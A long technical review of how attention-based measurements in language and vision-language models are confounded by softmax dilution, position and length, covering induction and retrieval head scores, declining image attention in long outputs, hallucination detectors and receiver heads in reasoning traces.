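Block lengths differ widely between studies. Bansal and colleagues report that Olsson and colleagues used blocks of 25 tokens. Fittschen and colleagues use 128, and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) uses 50. The last column of the table gives the example induction head's score in the second copy of the block.

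| Study | Tokens per block | Copies | Distance to nearest target | Score of example head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | 24 to 222 | 0.80 to 0.31 |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 49 | 0.67 |
| Fittschen and colleagues | 128 | 2 | 127 | 0.44 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | 999 | 0.09 |

Softmax dilution causes the whole decline, since the head's raw scores are the same in every row. With a threshold of 0.3, the head would count as an induction head at 128 tokens but not at 1,000. It would need a raw score of about 6.5 for the target to pass at 1,000 tokens, compared with about 4.4 at 128.

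Real heads don't necessarily follow this pattern. Bajaj and colleagues report that each model's average score across all its heads was between 0.26 and 0.54, even at 1,000 tokens. That is surprisingly high for a measure meant to pick out a few specialized heads. Most heads within a model also had similar scores, so small differences may determine which heads rank in the top 100.

The background level also depends on sequence length. Fittschen and colleagues put the chance level at 1/128, or 0.008, but queries in the second copy can attend to between 129 and 255 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over them would average 0.005, which is closer to the 0.006 they measured in an untrained model. The difference is negligible compared with a threshold of 0.3, but it would matter in a study of weak heads or early training.

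The number of copies matters because a token in the fourth copy has three earlier targets. Bansal and colleagues sum the attention to all of them, while Doan and colleagues count only the most recent. A head that split all its attention equally among the available targets would score 1.0 by the first method and 0.61 by the second. A preference for recent matches, like the one Farrell observed in a small model, would narrow the gap.

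Doan and colleagues also describe the target in two ways. In one sentence it is the earlier copy of the next token, 49 tokens back, and in another it is the earlier copy of the current token, 50 tokens back. A head that attends 50 tokens back in this test detects duplicates, which is different from induction. Studies should state the exact position they score, since an error of one token changes which heads they find.

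### Heads that respond to repetition in opposite ways

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) compared GPT-2 small's heads on natural and repeated text. They first measured the average attention each head gives from one type of token to another across a large corpus. They then used these averages to predict the head's output on a given text, based on which tokens are present but not their order. A head's deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its predicted and actual outputs, so it is 0 when the two point in the same direction.

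Adler and colleagues followed a passage of 128 real tokens with a copy of it and took their measurements in the copy. Compared with natural text, deviation rose most in four heads that respond to repetition, including L5H1 and L6H9, where it rose by 0.48 to 0.64. It fell in five heads whose output mainly carries information about position, from 0.395 to 0.166 in L2H7 and by 0.04 to 0.06 in the others.

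The positional heads have induction scores between 0.00 and 0.01, so they are not false positives of the induction test. Three of them attend mostly to the first token of the text, and position explains 91% to over 99% of the variance in their weight on it. These heads seem to compute position, so their sensitivity to it is not an artifact.

The rise in the other heads is indirect evidence that they match tokens. A head that always attended 127 tokens back would attend to a more or less arbitrary token in natural text, so its deviation should be high even without repetition. The induction heads' deviations were in the lowest third of the network on natural text and rose only with repetition.

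The fall in the positional heads is harder to interpret. Adler and colleagues suggest that a head that conveys position becomes more predictable when repetition is the only structure in the text. But the measurements on repeated text all come from the second copy, and these heads' outputs depend on position. Comparing natural and repeated text at the same positions would show how much of the fall repetition causes.

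### What a high induction score leaves out

A head can match tokens on random text but have a different function on ordinary text. GPT-2 small contains "name movers", heads that help the model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John spoke to" with the name that hasn't been repeated. Adler and colleagues measured induction scores of 0.35 to 0.45 for three of them, so a threshold of 0.3 would label these three as induction heads.

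*Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that heads may fall back on induction in random text because it offers no other useful pattern. It also warns against assuming that a high-scoring head in a large model uses the mechanism found in two-layer models, since the score measures only the head's behavior.

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether high-scoring heads matter for ordinary text. They trained a small model on English, copied parts of it into an otherwise untrained model, and trained that model on different English text. Copying the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads gave 79% of the improvement from copying the whole network body, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. A hand-built token-matching circuit did as well as copying the whole body, which is strong evidence that matching itself is useful. A head that always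 attends 127 tokens back would have no obvious use in ordinary text, where words recur at all distances.

### Comparing loss at two positions

Olsson and colleagues use a separate measure to connect induction heads with in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting tokens better as it sees more text. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so lower is better. If the average loss is 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means more in-context learning.

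During training, the score improved sharply as induction heads formed. But a model may predict the 500th token better than the 50th because it has copied a repeated name, identified the topic, or adapted to the author's style. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't isolate particular behaviors. They chose the 50th token partly because the model can usually tell the language and type of document by then, and they report that other positions led to the same conclusions. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on those two positions, but any comparison of an early token with a late one has the same ambiguity.

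The predicted tokens also differ. The beginning of a document may contain more names and headings than the middle, and averaging over many documents doesn't remove that difference. A stricter comparison would keep the predicted token and its position the same and replace the distant text with an equally long passage from another document. The increase in loss would measure how much the model had used the distant text.

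A reply to a reader in the comments on *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes a version of this test for individual heads, which replaces the distant text in the input of one head only. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant text despite low induction scores, so induction scores alone would miss part of the model's in-context processing.

Shuffling the earlier tokens also keeps the length constant, and tests whether the model uses their order. Adler and colleagues found that shuffling raised GPT-2's loss by 7.09 nats on prompts with a repeated random sequence and by 2.53 on natural text. On random tokens without repetition, the increase was 0.20, consistent with zero. The increase on natural text can't all be due to induction, since shuffling also destroys grammar.

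Olsson and colleagues also support their case for induction heads with ablations, which they consider strong causal evidence in small attention-only models. For large models, they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational and possibly confounded.

### Finding the needle

To find retrieval heads, researchers hide a short statement, the needle, in a long unrelated text and ask a question about it. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) inserts a sentence giving a secret passphrase of five random characters into extracts from old books. When the model is about to answer, Bayram checks which token each head attends to most. A head's score is the fraction of samples in which that token is part of the needle, and heads scoring above 0.1 count as retrieval heads. This simplifies an earlier criterion by Wu and colleagues,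 which also requires the attended token to match the one the model generates.

If the needle were always 500 tokens before the question, a head that always attended that far back would pass. Inserting the needle at a random depth prevents this, because in a 4,000-token text, a 12-token needle would cover any particular distance only about 0.3% of the time.

Bayram uses a fixed grid of five depths and four text lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. This is much better than a single depth, but some combinations put the needle at about the same distance from the end. For example, a needle halfway through 2,048 tokens is about as far from the end as one three quarters of the way through 4,096. A head that always attends about 1,024 tokens back could therefore find the needle in two of the 20 combinations and score 0.1, which is the threshold. Such a head is unlikely, and random depths would remove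 the coincidence without extra work.

Adding weak keys dilutes a head's attention but doesn't change which weight is largest, so dilution alone doesn't affect the retrieval score. Longer sequences can still lower the score, because any added token might receive more attention than the needle. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the needle receives the most attention about 90% of the time among 1,024 tokens but only 44% of the time among 8,192. An attention sink can also cause the test to miss a retrieval head. A head that consistently gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the needle scores zero.

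### How stable the list of retrieval heads is

Bayram reports that the number of detected heads depends on the threshold and on the length of the texts used for detection. Across runs with different sets of text lengths, the counts were 81 to 95 for OLMo-2-7B (the largest exceeds the smallest by 17%), 58 to 64 for Qwen2.5-7B (10%) and 96 to 98 for Mistral-7B (2%). This was not a controlled test of length, so the ranges don't show how much length contributed. Similar counts also don't guarantee that the same heads were detected each time.

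Changing the metric had a larger effect. Bayram compared the original score with a stricter one, which measures attention from the tokens of the correct answer back to the needle. In OLMo, the two scores' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.54. Bayram considers a rank correlation uninformative for Qwen because 86% of its heads have a score of exactly zero. Of the heads that appeared on either score's list of top heads, 47% were on both lists in OLMo and 22% in Qwen.

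Removing the outputs of 87 detected heads in OLMo reduced accuracy on the needle test from 1.00 to 0.00, and removing 58 in Qwen reduced it to 0.58. Removing the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. The detected heads therefore matter for the task as a group, but an individual head's place on the list depends partly on the scoring method.

In Mistral, the choice of score changed the interpretation. Bayram disabled the slowest-rotating entries of the rotary encoding in half of the detected heads, then did the same in other heads from the same layers. With heads selected by the original score, accuracy fell by 0.205, but it fell further, to 0.585, when the entries were disabled in the comparison heads. This suggested that retrieval in Mistral didn't depend on a specialized group of heads. With heads selected by the stricter score, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.00, and disabling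 the entries in the comparison heads had no effect. The original score had evidently missed many of the relevant heads, though this comparison used a single random seed.

### Scoring what a head writes

Both of Bayram's metrics measure where a head attends. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, also measure what it writes. Their method is meant for questions that take some interpretation to answer. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. A useful head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and make "Yuki" more likely, although the two don't match.

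For each token $j$ that a head reads, the method computes

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the direction in the model's output space that raises the score of the correct answer. A large attention weight contributes nothing if the head writes in an unrelated direction. The method then compares the needle's $L$ tokens with the rest of the $n$ visible tokens:

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{L}{n-L}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j .$$

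The fraction rescales the contribution of the rest of the text to the length of the needle. Suppose a needle of 10 tokens contributes 1.5 in total, and the other 1,000 tokens contribute 20. Rescaling turns the 20 into 0.2, so the head's score is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Without rescaling, the other tokens would seem far more important than the needle simply because there are more of them. If every token contributes the same amount, the score is zero at any length.

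Rescaling the background term corrects for the size of the two regions, but not for the needle's share of attention shrinking as the text gets longer. Suppose the needle is one token with a pre-softmax attention score of 5, and every other token has a score of 0 and contributes nothing to the answer's score. If the head adds 2 to the answer's score per unit of attention on the needle, its result is 0.26 with 1,000 tokens and 0.06 with 5,000. Rescaling doesn't change either result because the background term is zero.

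Gema and colleagues use texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and average the results without normalizing each trial, so the shorter texts would dominate this head's score. They also keep only trials the model answers correctly. If a model fails more often on long texts, its heads' scores will come mostly from short ones. Reporting scores separately for each length would avoid both problems.

The method nevertheless finds heads that matter for retrieval. On Qwen3-8B, ablating its top 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' criterion left this score at 0.292 or higher. As a further control, ablating heads that supported the correct answer mainly from outside the needle had little effect.

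Gema and colleagues also applied the same needle-versus-background comparison to attention weights alone, to see how much the written output adds. Ablating the top 50 heads by that score left Qwen3-8B at 0.148, so much of the improvement over the older criterion came from the comparison itself. The full method did clearly better on three of six models and about equally well on two. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version was more effective when ablating 20 or 50 heads. The ranking of individual heads was less certain, since only two of the top ten on Qwen3-8B were also in the top ten by activation patching.

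## Attention that declines as the output grows

Each token a model generates becomes another key for later queries, so softmax dilution can lower attention to the start of the context as the response grows. Researchers have studied this effect most in vision-language models, which convert an image into hundreds or thousands of tokens and place them early in the context, before the generated text. These models also make more mistakes late in long responses, and a common explanation is that their heads have stopped attending to the image.

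### A decline in nearly every head

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *IKOD*, measured the decline in eight vision-language models while each model described 500 photographs. For every generated token, they summed the attention weights on all the image tokens and averaged the result over heads and layers. Between the first and last twentieth of a caption, image attention fell by 53% to 80% in seven of the models and by 26% in the eighth, InstructBLIP, which compresses each image into 32 tokens. In the models they plotted head by head, image attention fell in 91.1% to 99.5% of the heads. A decline in so many heads suggests a cause that acts on all of them, such as the growing number of keys.

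Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in eight models answering reasoning questions. Image attention peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell. The late part of their curves averages only the responses that run that long, sometimes as few as a fifth, so some of the late decline could reflect which questions get long answers. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because every caption contributes to every twentieth.

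Yang and colleagues also connect the decline to errors. Within the same caption, objects that weren't in the photograph appeared 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than real ones and received 0.1% to 9.7% less image attention. But the later position could explain the lower attention. If image attention fell in a straight line by 60% over a caption, an object mentioned 60% of the way through would get 9% less attention than one mentioned halfway, whether or not it was real. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would remove the effect of position.

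### Why a fixed image loses share

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Visual Memory*, derive an upper limit on image attention. Let $Z_I$ be the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the $M$ image tokens, and $Z_T$ the same sum for $t$ text tokens. The image's share of attention is then

$$\frac{Z_I}{Z_I + Z_T} \le \frac{\beta}{\beta + \mu t}, \qquad \beta = M e^{s_{\max}} .$$

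The proof applies softmax dilution to a group of tokens. It assumes that the number of image tokens is fixed, that no image token scores above $s_{\max}$, and that the exponentiated scores of the text tokens average at least $\mu$. With 256 image tokens, $s_{\max} = 2$ and $\mu = 1$, the image tokens' combined share of attention is at most 0.95 after 100 text tokens, 0.65 after 1,000 and 0.16 after 10,000.

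The actual share can rise or fall beneath this upper limit because every query has its own scores. The limit can also be too high to be informative. If $s_{\max}$ were 10, it would still be 0.998 after 10,000 tokens. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves a similar limit for the tokens of any prompt and checks when it becomes informative. In the first few layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores was typically 17 to 18. With a gap that large, the limit is uninformative until the text is many millions of tokens long. The theorem therefore explains why image attention must eventually fall, but not how fast it falls in a response of ordinary length.

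To measure how fast image attention declines, Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to describe pictures in extreme detail. Image attention fell roughly in proportion to $1/t$. The ratio of $Z_T$ to $Z_I$ grew steadily at first, then leveled off at nearly 100. This plateau violates the third assumption, because the average over text tokens must shrink if their total stops growing. The $1/t$ rule therefore describes only the earlier phase.

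The derivation is not specific to images, so a paragraph of instructions in the same place would lose attention share in the same way. It also doesn't depend on the model making errors, so a measured decline of the predicted shape is not evidence that the model has become less accurate.

### Precision and attention in chart extraction

Captions are a weak test of the link to errors because most of their words can't be checked against the image. Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026), in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, used a task in which every item has a definite location. They asked five vision-language models to list the coordinates of all the points in 175 charts from biomedical articles and 300 synthetic charts. A point counted as correct if it was close to an actual marker. On scatter plots, every model had a lower share of correct points in the last quarter of its output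 than in the first, by 10 to 22 percentage points on the real charts and by about 5 to 9 on the synthetic ones.

The models write points from left to right, so late points also come from the right side of the chart, which might be harder to read. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna to write from right to left. After they adjusted for uneven human annotation, the drop in precision from left to right shrank from 5.1 percentage points to 0.8 and was no longer significant. The other models didn't reliably follow the instruction, so Goel and colleagues mirrored the synthetic charts instead. On charts with a single data series, precision on the same points was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote them late. Mirroring also moves the points to the other side of the image, so it can't separate the two explanations by itself. But reversing the order leaves the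 image unchanged, and the two results together are good evidence that position in the output affects precision.

The researchers measured attention in only one model, a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had fine-tuned for the task. They averaged the weights over all the heads in the ten layers that attend to the full context. For each of 50 real charts, attention to the image fell over the course of the output and attention to the generated text rose. Competition from the generated text could produce both changes even if every image token kept the same score.

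Goel and colleagues therefore also measured image attention as a share of attention to the prompt. For a single query and head, the generated text's scores cancel out of this ratio because image and prompt weights have the same softmax denominator. In the example below, the exponentiated scores add up to 100 for the prompt's text and 300 for the image, except in the last row, where the image's total drops to 200.

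| Case | Total for generated text | Weight on image | Weight on prompt text | Image's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the output | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Late, image scores unchanged | 1,600 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Late, image scores lower | 1,600 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The share fell in 38 of the 50 charts. If it were equally likely to rise or fall, we would expect it to fall in about 25, so competition from generated text probably isn't the whole explanation. In the other 12 charts, competition could be the whole explanation.

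Competition can still affect this ratio in one way, through the averaging over heads. Suppose one head first gives 0.9 of its attention to the image and 0.1 to the prompt's text, and a second head does the reverse. If the generated text later takes nine tenths of the first head's attention and none of the second's, the image's share of the averaged attention to the prompt falls from 0.50 to 0.17, even though the scores for the image and the prompt's text haven't changed. Taking the ratio within each head before averaging would prevent this. The image's share could also fall if the heads shifted attention from the image to an attention sink in the prompt's text rather than to the instructions.

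### Collapsed outputs and individual errors

In some outputs, the model abruptly stops following the image and writes a regular pattern instead, such as an evenly spaced grid or a copy of an earlier series. Goel and colleagues call this collapse. For 24 synthetic scatter plots, they divided the output into bins of 50 points and examined the bin in which collapse began. Attention to the image was 5.8 percentage points lower for the collapsed points than for the points before them in the same bin, and attention to generated text was 7.3 percentage points higher.

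Using a single bin limits the effect of position but doesn't remove it. Wherever the collapse begins in a 50-point bin, the points after it are on average 25 places later than the points before it. Some of the 5.8-point difference must therefore come from the general decline, and, as expected, the difference grew when Goel and colleagues used wider bins. Outputs that didn't collapse would show how much attention normally falls over the same 25 places. It is also unclear whether higher attention to generated text causes the collapse or results from it, since a model copying its own earlier series has to read that series.

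The most direct test compares correct and incorrect points at the same position in the output. Image attention differed between the two groups by only 0.1 percentage points (p = 0.50). Without this control, incorrect points would probably have had less image attention, because both precision and image attention decline as the output grows.

The result counts against using average image attention to detect individual errors in this model. It also makes it unlikely that a point is wrong because the heads, on average, attended less to the image than they usually do at that position. But the average covers all the heads and the whole image, so it might not change if a head attended to the wrong marker as strongly as it would to the right one, or if only a few important heads changed.

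Comparing correct and incorrect points at the same position also doesn't rule out harm from the general decline in image attention. If low image attention made every point at position 300 less reliable, correct and incorrect points there would still have the same image attention. Only an experiment that changes attention or the amount of preceding text can test for this shared effect.

### Experiments on the decline

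Goel and colleagues ran one such experiment on the fine-tuned model. They wrote the first 20 to 200 points of its answer themselves, all correct, and always stopped at the same place in the chart. Precision on the next 50 points was 56.7% when they had written 20 points and 58.0% when they had written 200. If dilution by the preceding text caused many errors, precision should have dropped.

The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.4 percentage points per 100 points of history to a gain of 6.4. The experiment rules out a large effect of history length, but not one the size of the loss on mirrored charts, where the same model lost an estimated 2.8 percentage points of precision per 100 points it had written itself. Even after the shortest history, the model collapsed within the next 50 points in about half of the charts, so a long output isn't necessary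 for collapse.

Sammani and Deligiannis also deleted all the image tokens partway through the response. Deleting them after 50 generated tokens often hurt accuracy. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 64.6% on a set of mathematics problems. Deleting them after 200 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 5.6 points in the remaining one.

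Many responses ended before the 200th token, so nothing was deleted in those cases. The mathematics results are more informative than most because several models regularly wrote longer answers there. They suggest that a model can get what it needs from a diagram early and then reason from its own text, in which case declining image attention is harmless. This result may not apply to chart extraction, where each new point requires looking at the image again.

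Methods that restore attention to the image provide some evidence on the other side. Yang and colleagues merge groups of text tokens by averaging their keys and values, so fewer text tokens compete with the image for attention, and combine the resulting predictions with the normal ones. This reduced hallucinated objects in all eight models. But it also helped on POPE, a set of short questions about whether an object is in the picture. A model answering one has hardly written anything, so the benefit there can't come from reversing a decline over the response. More attention to the image may help in general.

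### Response length as a baseline

The same problem affects detectors of hallucinations in text. If wrong answers tend to be longer, any quantity that changes with length will partly distinguish them from right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well length alone does this, using three question-answering datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with another language model judging the answers. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns give the correlation between the detector's score and response length.

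| Method | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation, Llama | Correlation, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings in ten answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Eigenscore (variety in the internal vectors of ten answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | – | – |
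| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | – | – |

On Mistral, average length outperformed every method in the table except semantic entropy. On Llama, it came within 0.03 of Eigenscore. A detector that correlates strongly with length may also measure something else, but if it can't outperform length, its performance isn't evidence that it does.

The method of labeling answers can add to the problem. Many studies count an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always failed this test, even when they were correct, so detectors that respond to length score higher with ROUGE labels. For Mistral on Google search questions, one detector based on internal vectors scored 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 when a language model judged the same answers.

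None of these detectors uses attention weights, but the results set a standard for detectors that do, because attention to the source text also changes as an answer gets longer.

### Attention-based detectors

The detector in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025) labels each token of a response using three features from every head: the average attention the token receives, how evenly that attention is spread over later tokens, and how widely the token itself attends. To correct for position, they multiply each attention weight by the query's position and divide each entropy by its maximum.

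The multiplication fully removes the effect of position for a head that attends evenly, since a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$ becomes 1 everywhere. As with normalized entropy, it overcorrects for a focused head. Suppose a head always attends one token back in a 100-token response. The head attends to the tenth and ninetieth tokens in the same way, but their corrected averages are 0.12 and 8.3, so a classifier could estimate a token's position from that head alone.

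The classifier also receives position encodings, so it can learn that hallucinations are more common in certain parts of a response, whatever the attention features contain. Ogasa and Arase compared the detector with a fine-tuned language model and an earlier attention-based detector. It beat the fine-tuned model on summaries (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 44.5 compared with 41.6) and on text generated from data tables (55.3 compared with 50.4), but not on question answering. Comparing it with a classifier given only position and response length would show how much the attention features add.

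In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) select the head in each layer that gives the most attention to the previous token. They report that this attention drops when the model makes a factual error. When Llama-3.1-8B incorrectly listed a falcon among the things Henry VIII holds in a portrait, one head's attention from "falcon" to the preceding token dropped sharply. Length can't explain a sudden drop within one answer, because neighboring tokens have almost the same number of keys. A change in the type of word might explain it, so a correct noun in the same place would be a useful comparison.

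They also compare average attention between correct and incorrect answers. They sort the answers by quality alone, so length could contribute to any difference. Suppose a head's attention score is 5 for the previous token and 0 for every other token, and the prompt has 50 tokens. The head's average weight on the previous token would be 0.71 over a 20-token answer and 0.65 over a 60-token answer.

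The detector's final score has a further dependence on length. It gives each token a confidence

$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1},$$

where $P_i$ is the probability the model gave the token, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's weight on the previous token, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first token's confidence is just its probability. The uncertainty of the answer is the average of $-\log c_i$, which looks like a correction for length. But suppose every token has a probability of 0.9, the head always gives the previous token a weight of 0.7, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Confidence then falls from 0.90 at the first token to 0.68 at the second and settles at 0.41. The answer's uncertainty is 0.24 if it has two tokens, 0.51 if it has five and 0.79 if it has 20, although the model is equally sure of every token.

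This means that wrong answers would get higher scores on average just for being longer, so the comparison with length alone matters more for this method than its averaging suggests. The detector may still work for reasons other than length. Vazhentsev and colleagues report better results than 15 other methods across nine models and twelve datasets.

### Receiver heads in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so position can affect a head's score even more. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for heads that pick out important steps in this text. They used 20 responses that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote to mathematics problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences each. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received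 from all the sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated this attention on a few sentences.

They identify these heads by kurtosis, which measures how strongly a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a bell curve. A head that gives all its long-range attention to one sentence has a kurtosis of about $n-2$, where $n$ is the number of sentences scored. That is about 138 for 140 sentences and 48 for 50, so the score also depends on the length of the trace.

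Kurtosis doesn't indicate why a sentence stands out. A head that always attends to the first sentence, perhaps because that sentence contains an attention sink, would get the highest possible kurtosis score without responding to the reasoning.

To check that receiver heads are consistent, Bogdan and colleagues calculated each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67. This split-half reliability shows that the scores aren't mostly noise from particular problems, but it can't exclude a positional cause, because position works the same way in both halves. Every trace has a first sentence, so a head that always attends to it would score high in both halves and strengthen the correlation.

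Bogdan and colleagues applied two related controls. They left out pairs of sentences fewer than four places apart, which prevents heads that attend to nearby text from dominating the results. They also compared ablating receiver heads with ablating other heads from the same layers, since receiver heads are more common in later layers. Neither control holds the position of the sentence receiving attention constant, and they acknowledge that this position confounds the receiver-head analysis.

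Position can have a large effect even without an attention sink. If a head spreads its attention evenly and all sentences have the same length, the first sentence in a 144-sentence trace scores three times as high as the hundredth, because its average includes early queries, which have few keys to attend to. Such a trend would also make different heads appear to agree. The sentences that the 16 strongest receiver heads attended to had an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, but the correlation was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

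Some results don't fit the explanation that receiver heads simply attend to the opening of a trace. These heads attended more to sentences that plan, express doubt or check earlier work than to sentences that calculate, and checking tends to come in the second half of a trace. Sentences that received more attention from these heads also had more influence on later sentences, as measured by regenerating the trace without them, but the rank correlation was only 0.22, and position could affect both measures. A better test would compare planning and calculating sentences at the same position in different traces.

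The ablation shows that the heads matter as a large group. Accuracy was 64.1% with the model intact, 27.7% without the 512 heads of highest kurtosis, and 37.3% without 512 comparison heads. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The larger drop from removing the high-kurtosis heads doesn't show that receiver heads recognize important sentences, because heads that attend by position can also be important, as Voita and colleagues found in translation models.

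### How much of a prompt remains

Studies of long outputs often treat attention to the prompt as a measure of how much the model still uses it. Xiang tested how much of the prompt's influence remains by comparing two runs with different prompts followed by identical text. Any difference between the model's internal vectors at the same place in that text must come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens. Beyond the first layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7, so a tenfold increase in $t$ left 20% to 28% of the difference. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the same increase would reduce the prompt's share to about 10% of its earlier value. The difference between completely unrelated prompts started larger but shrank at nearly the same rate as the difference between prompts that differed in one word.

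Xiang concludes that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to this loss. They can understate what remains because a much later token can get information about the prompt from a token near the start of the response, without attending to the prompt directly. This is clear in untrained models, where attention is almost even, so the prompt's share falls nearly tenfold when the text becomes ten times longer. In the last layer of an untrained 160-million-parameter model, however, the difference between the two runs falls by a factor of only 2.3.

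Attention weights can also overstate how much a head still uses the prompt as the response grows. An attention sink at the first token counts as part of the prompt and may keep a large weight throughout the response, but it needn't contain anything specific to that prompt. If the first token is a standard start marker, it is the same for every prompt. A head that gives it 0.6 of its attention at every step would seem to use the prompt steadily, even if it gave no attention to the instructions.

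Dilution still contributes to the forgetting. Early in training, Xiang could stop the decay by raising the prompt's attention scores enough to compensate. This intervention shows that the amount of attention on the prompt affects what the model retains, which the attention weights alone could not show.

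## Ways of adding filler and what each one tests

Researchers can lengthen a prompt by adding filler while keeping the task the same. Where the filler goes determines what this tests. The table shows how six manipulations, each involving 1,000 tokens, affect a prompt in which a piece of evidence comes before a question. The query is the last token of the question, and the key is a token in the evidence.

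| Manipulation | Prefix size | Query position | Query-key distance | Competing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler before the evidence | +1,000 | +1,000 | 0 | Depends on the filler |
| Filler between evidence and query | +1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 | Depends on the filler |
| Filler after the query | 0 | 0 | 0 | None added |
| Replacement with text of equal length | 0 | 0 | 0 | Changes |
| Every position index raised by 1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | 0 | None added |
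| Masked filler between evidence and query | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 | None added |

A position index is the number that the position encoding uses for a token. It normally matches the token's place in the text, but researchers can change it without moving the token. With masked filler, the attention mask hides the filler from all later tokens, but the filler still counts toward those tokens' position indices.

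None of these manipulations changes prefix size alone. In a rotary model, however, raising every index by the same amount leaves the distances between tokens and the attention scores unchanged. If filler before the evidence has an effect in such a model, the cause must be the larger prefix or the content of the filler.

Prefix size probably matters most in very short prompts. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) estimated how much absolute position improves a prediction of attention based on distance alone. In three rotary models, most of the effect occurred in the first 25 tokens. Removing the causal mask reduced the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. They attribute this reduction to the softmax denominator no longer growing with position.

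Filler at the start of a text can also change the attention sink. Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama and Mistral models, moving the start marker later moved the sink with it. Qwen2.5-3B has no automatic start marker, so its sink is whatever token comes first, and some heads pass on information about which token that is. Placing the filler after the first token avoids this.

Filler after the query can't affect that query in a causal model. But if the model answers after the filler, the token that produces the answer has a longer prefix and is farther from the evidence. The model can also use the filler tokens for extra computation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, asked models to answer mathematics problems without writing out reasoning. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. On arithmetic,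 adding the numbers 1 to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that attention in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 carries information from the question through the filler to the answer. Swapping the keys and values stored at the filler positions between two examples also swapped their answers. A head that attends to this filler may therefore be reading intermediate results. Filler before the question can't contain such results, because its tokens can't attend to the question.

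### Neutral and competing text at equal length

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared neutral, competing and masked filler while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence fixed. Each text contained a piece of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ended by asking for the river's code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler used the same sentence as the evidence, but with a different code and a noun drawn at random from a list of 51. Liu calls this a "visible-control protocol" because it includes neutral filler that the model can read.

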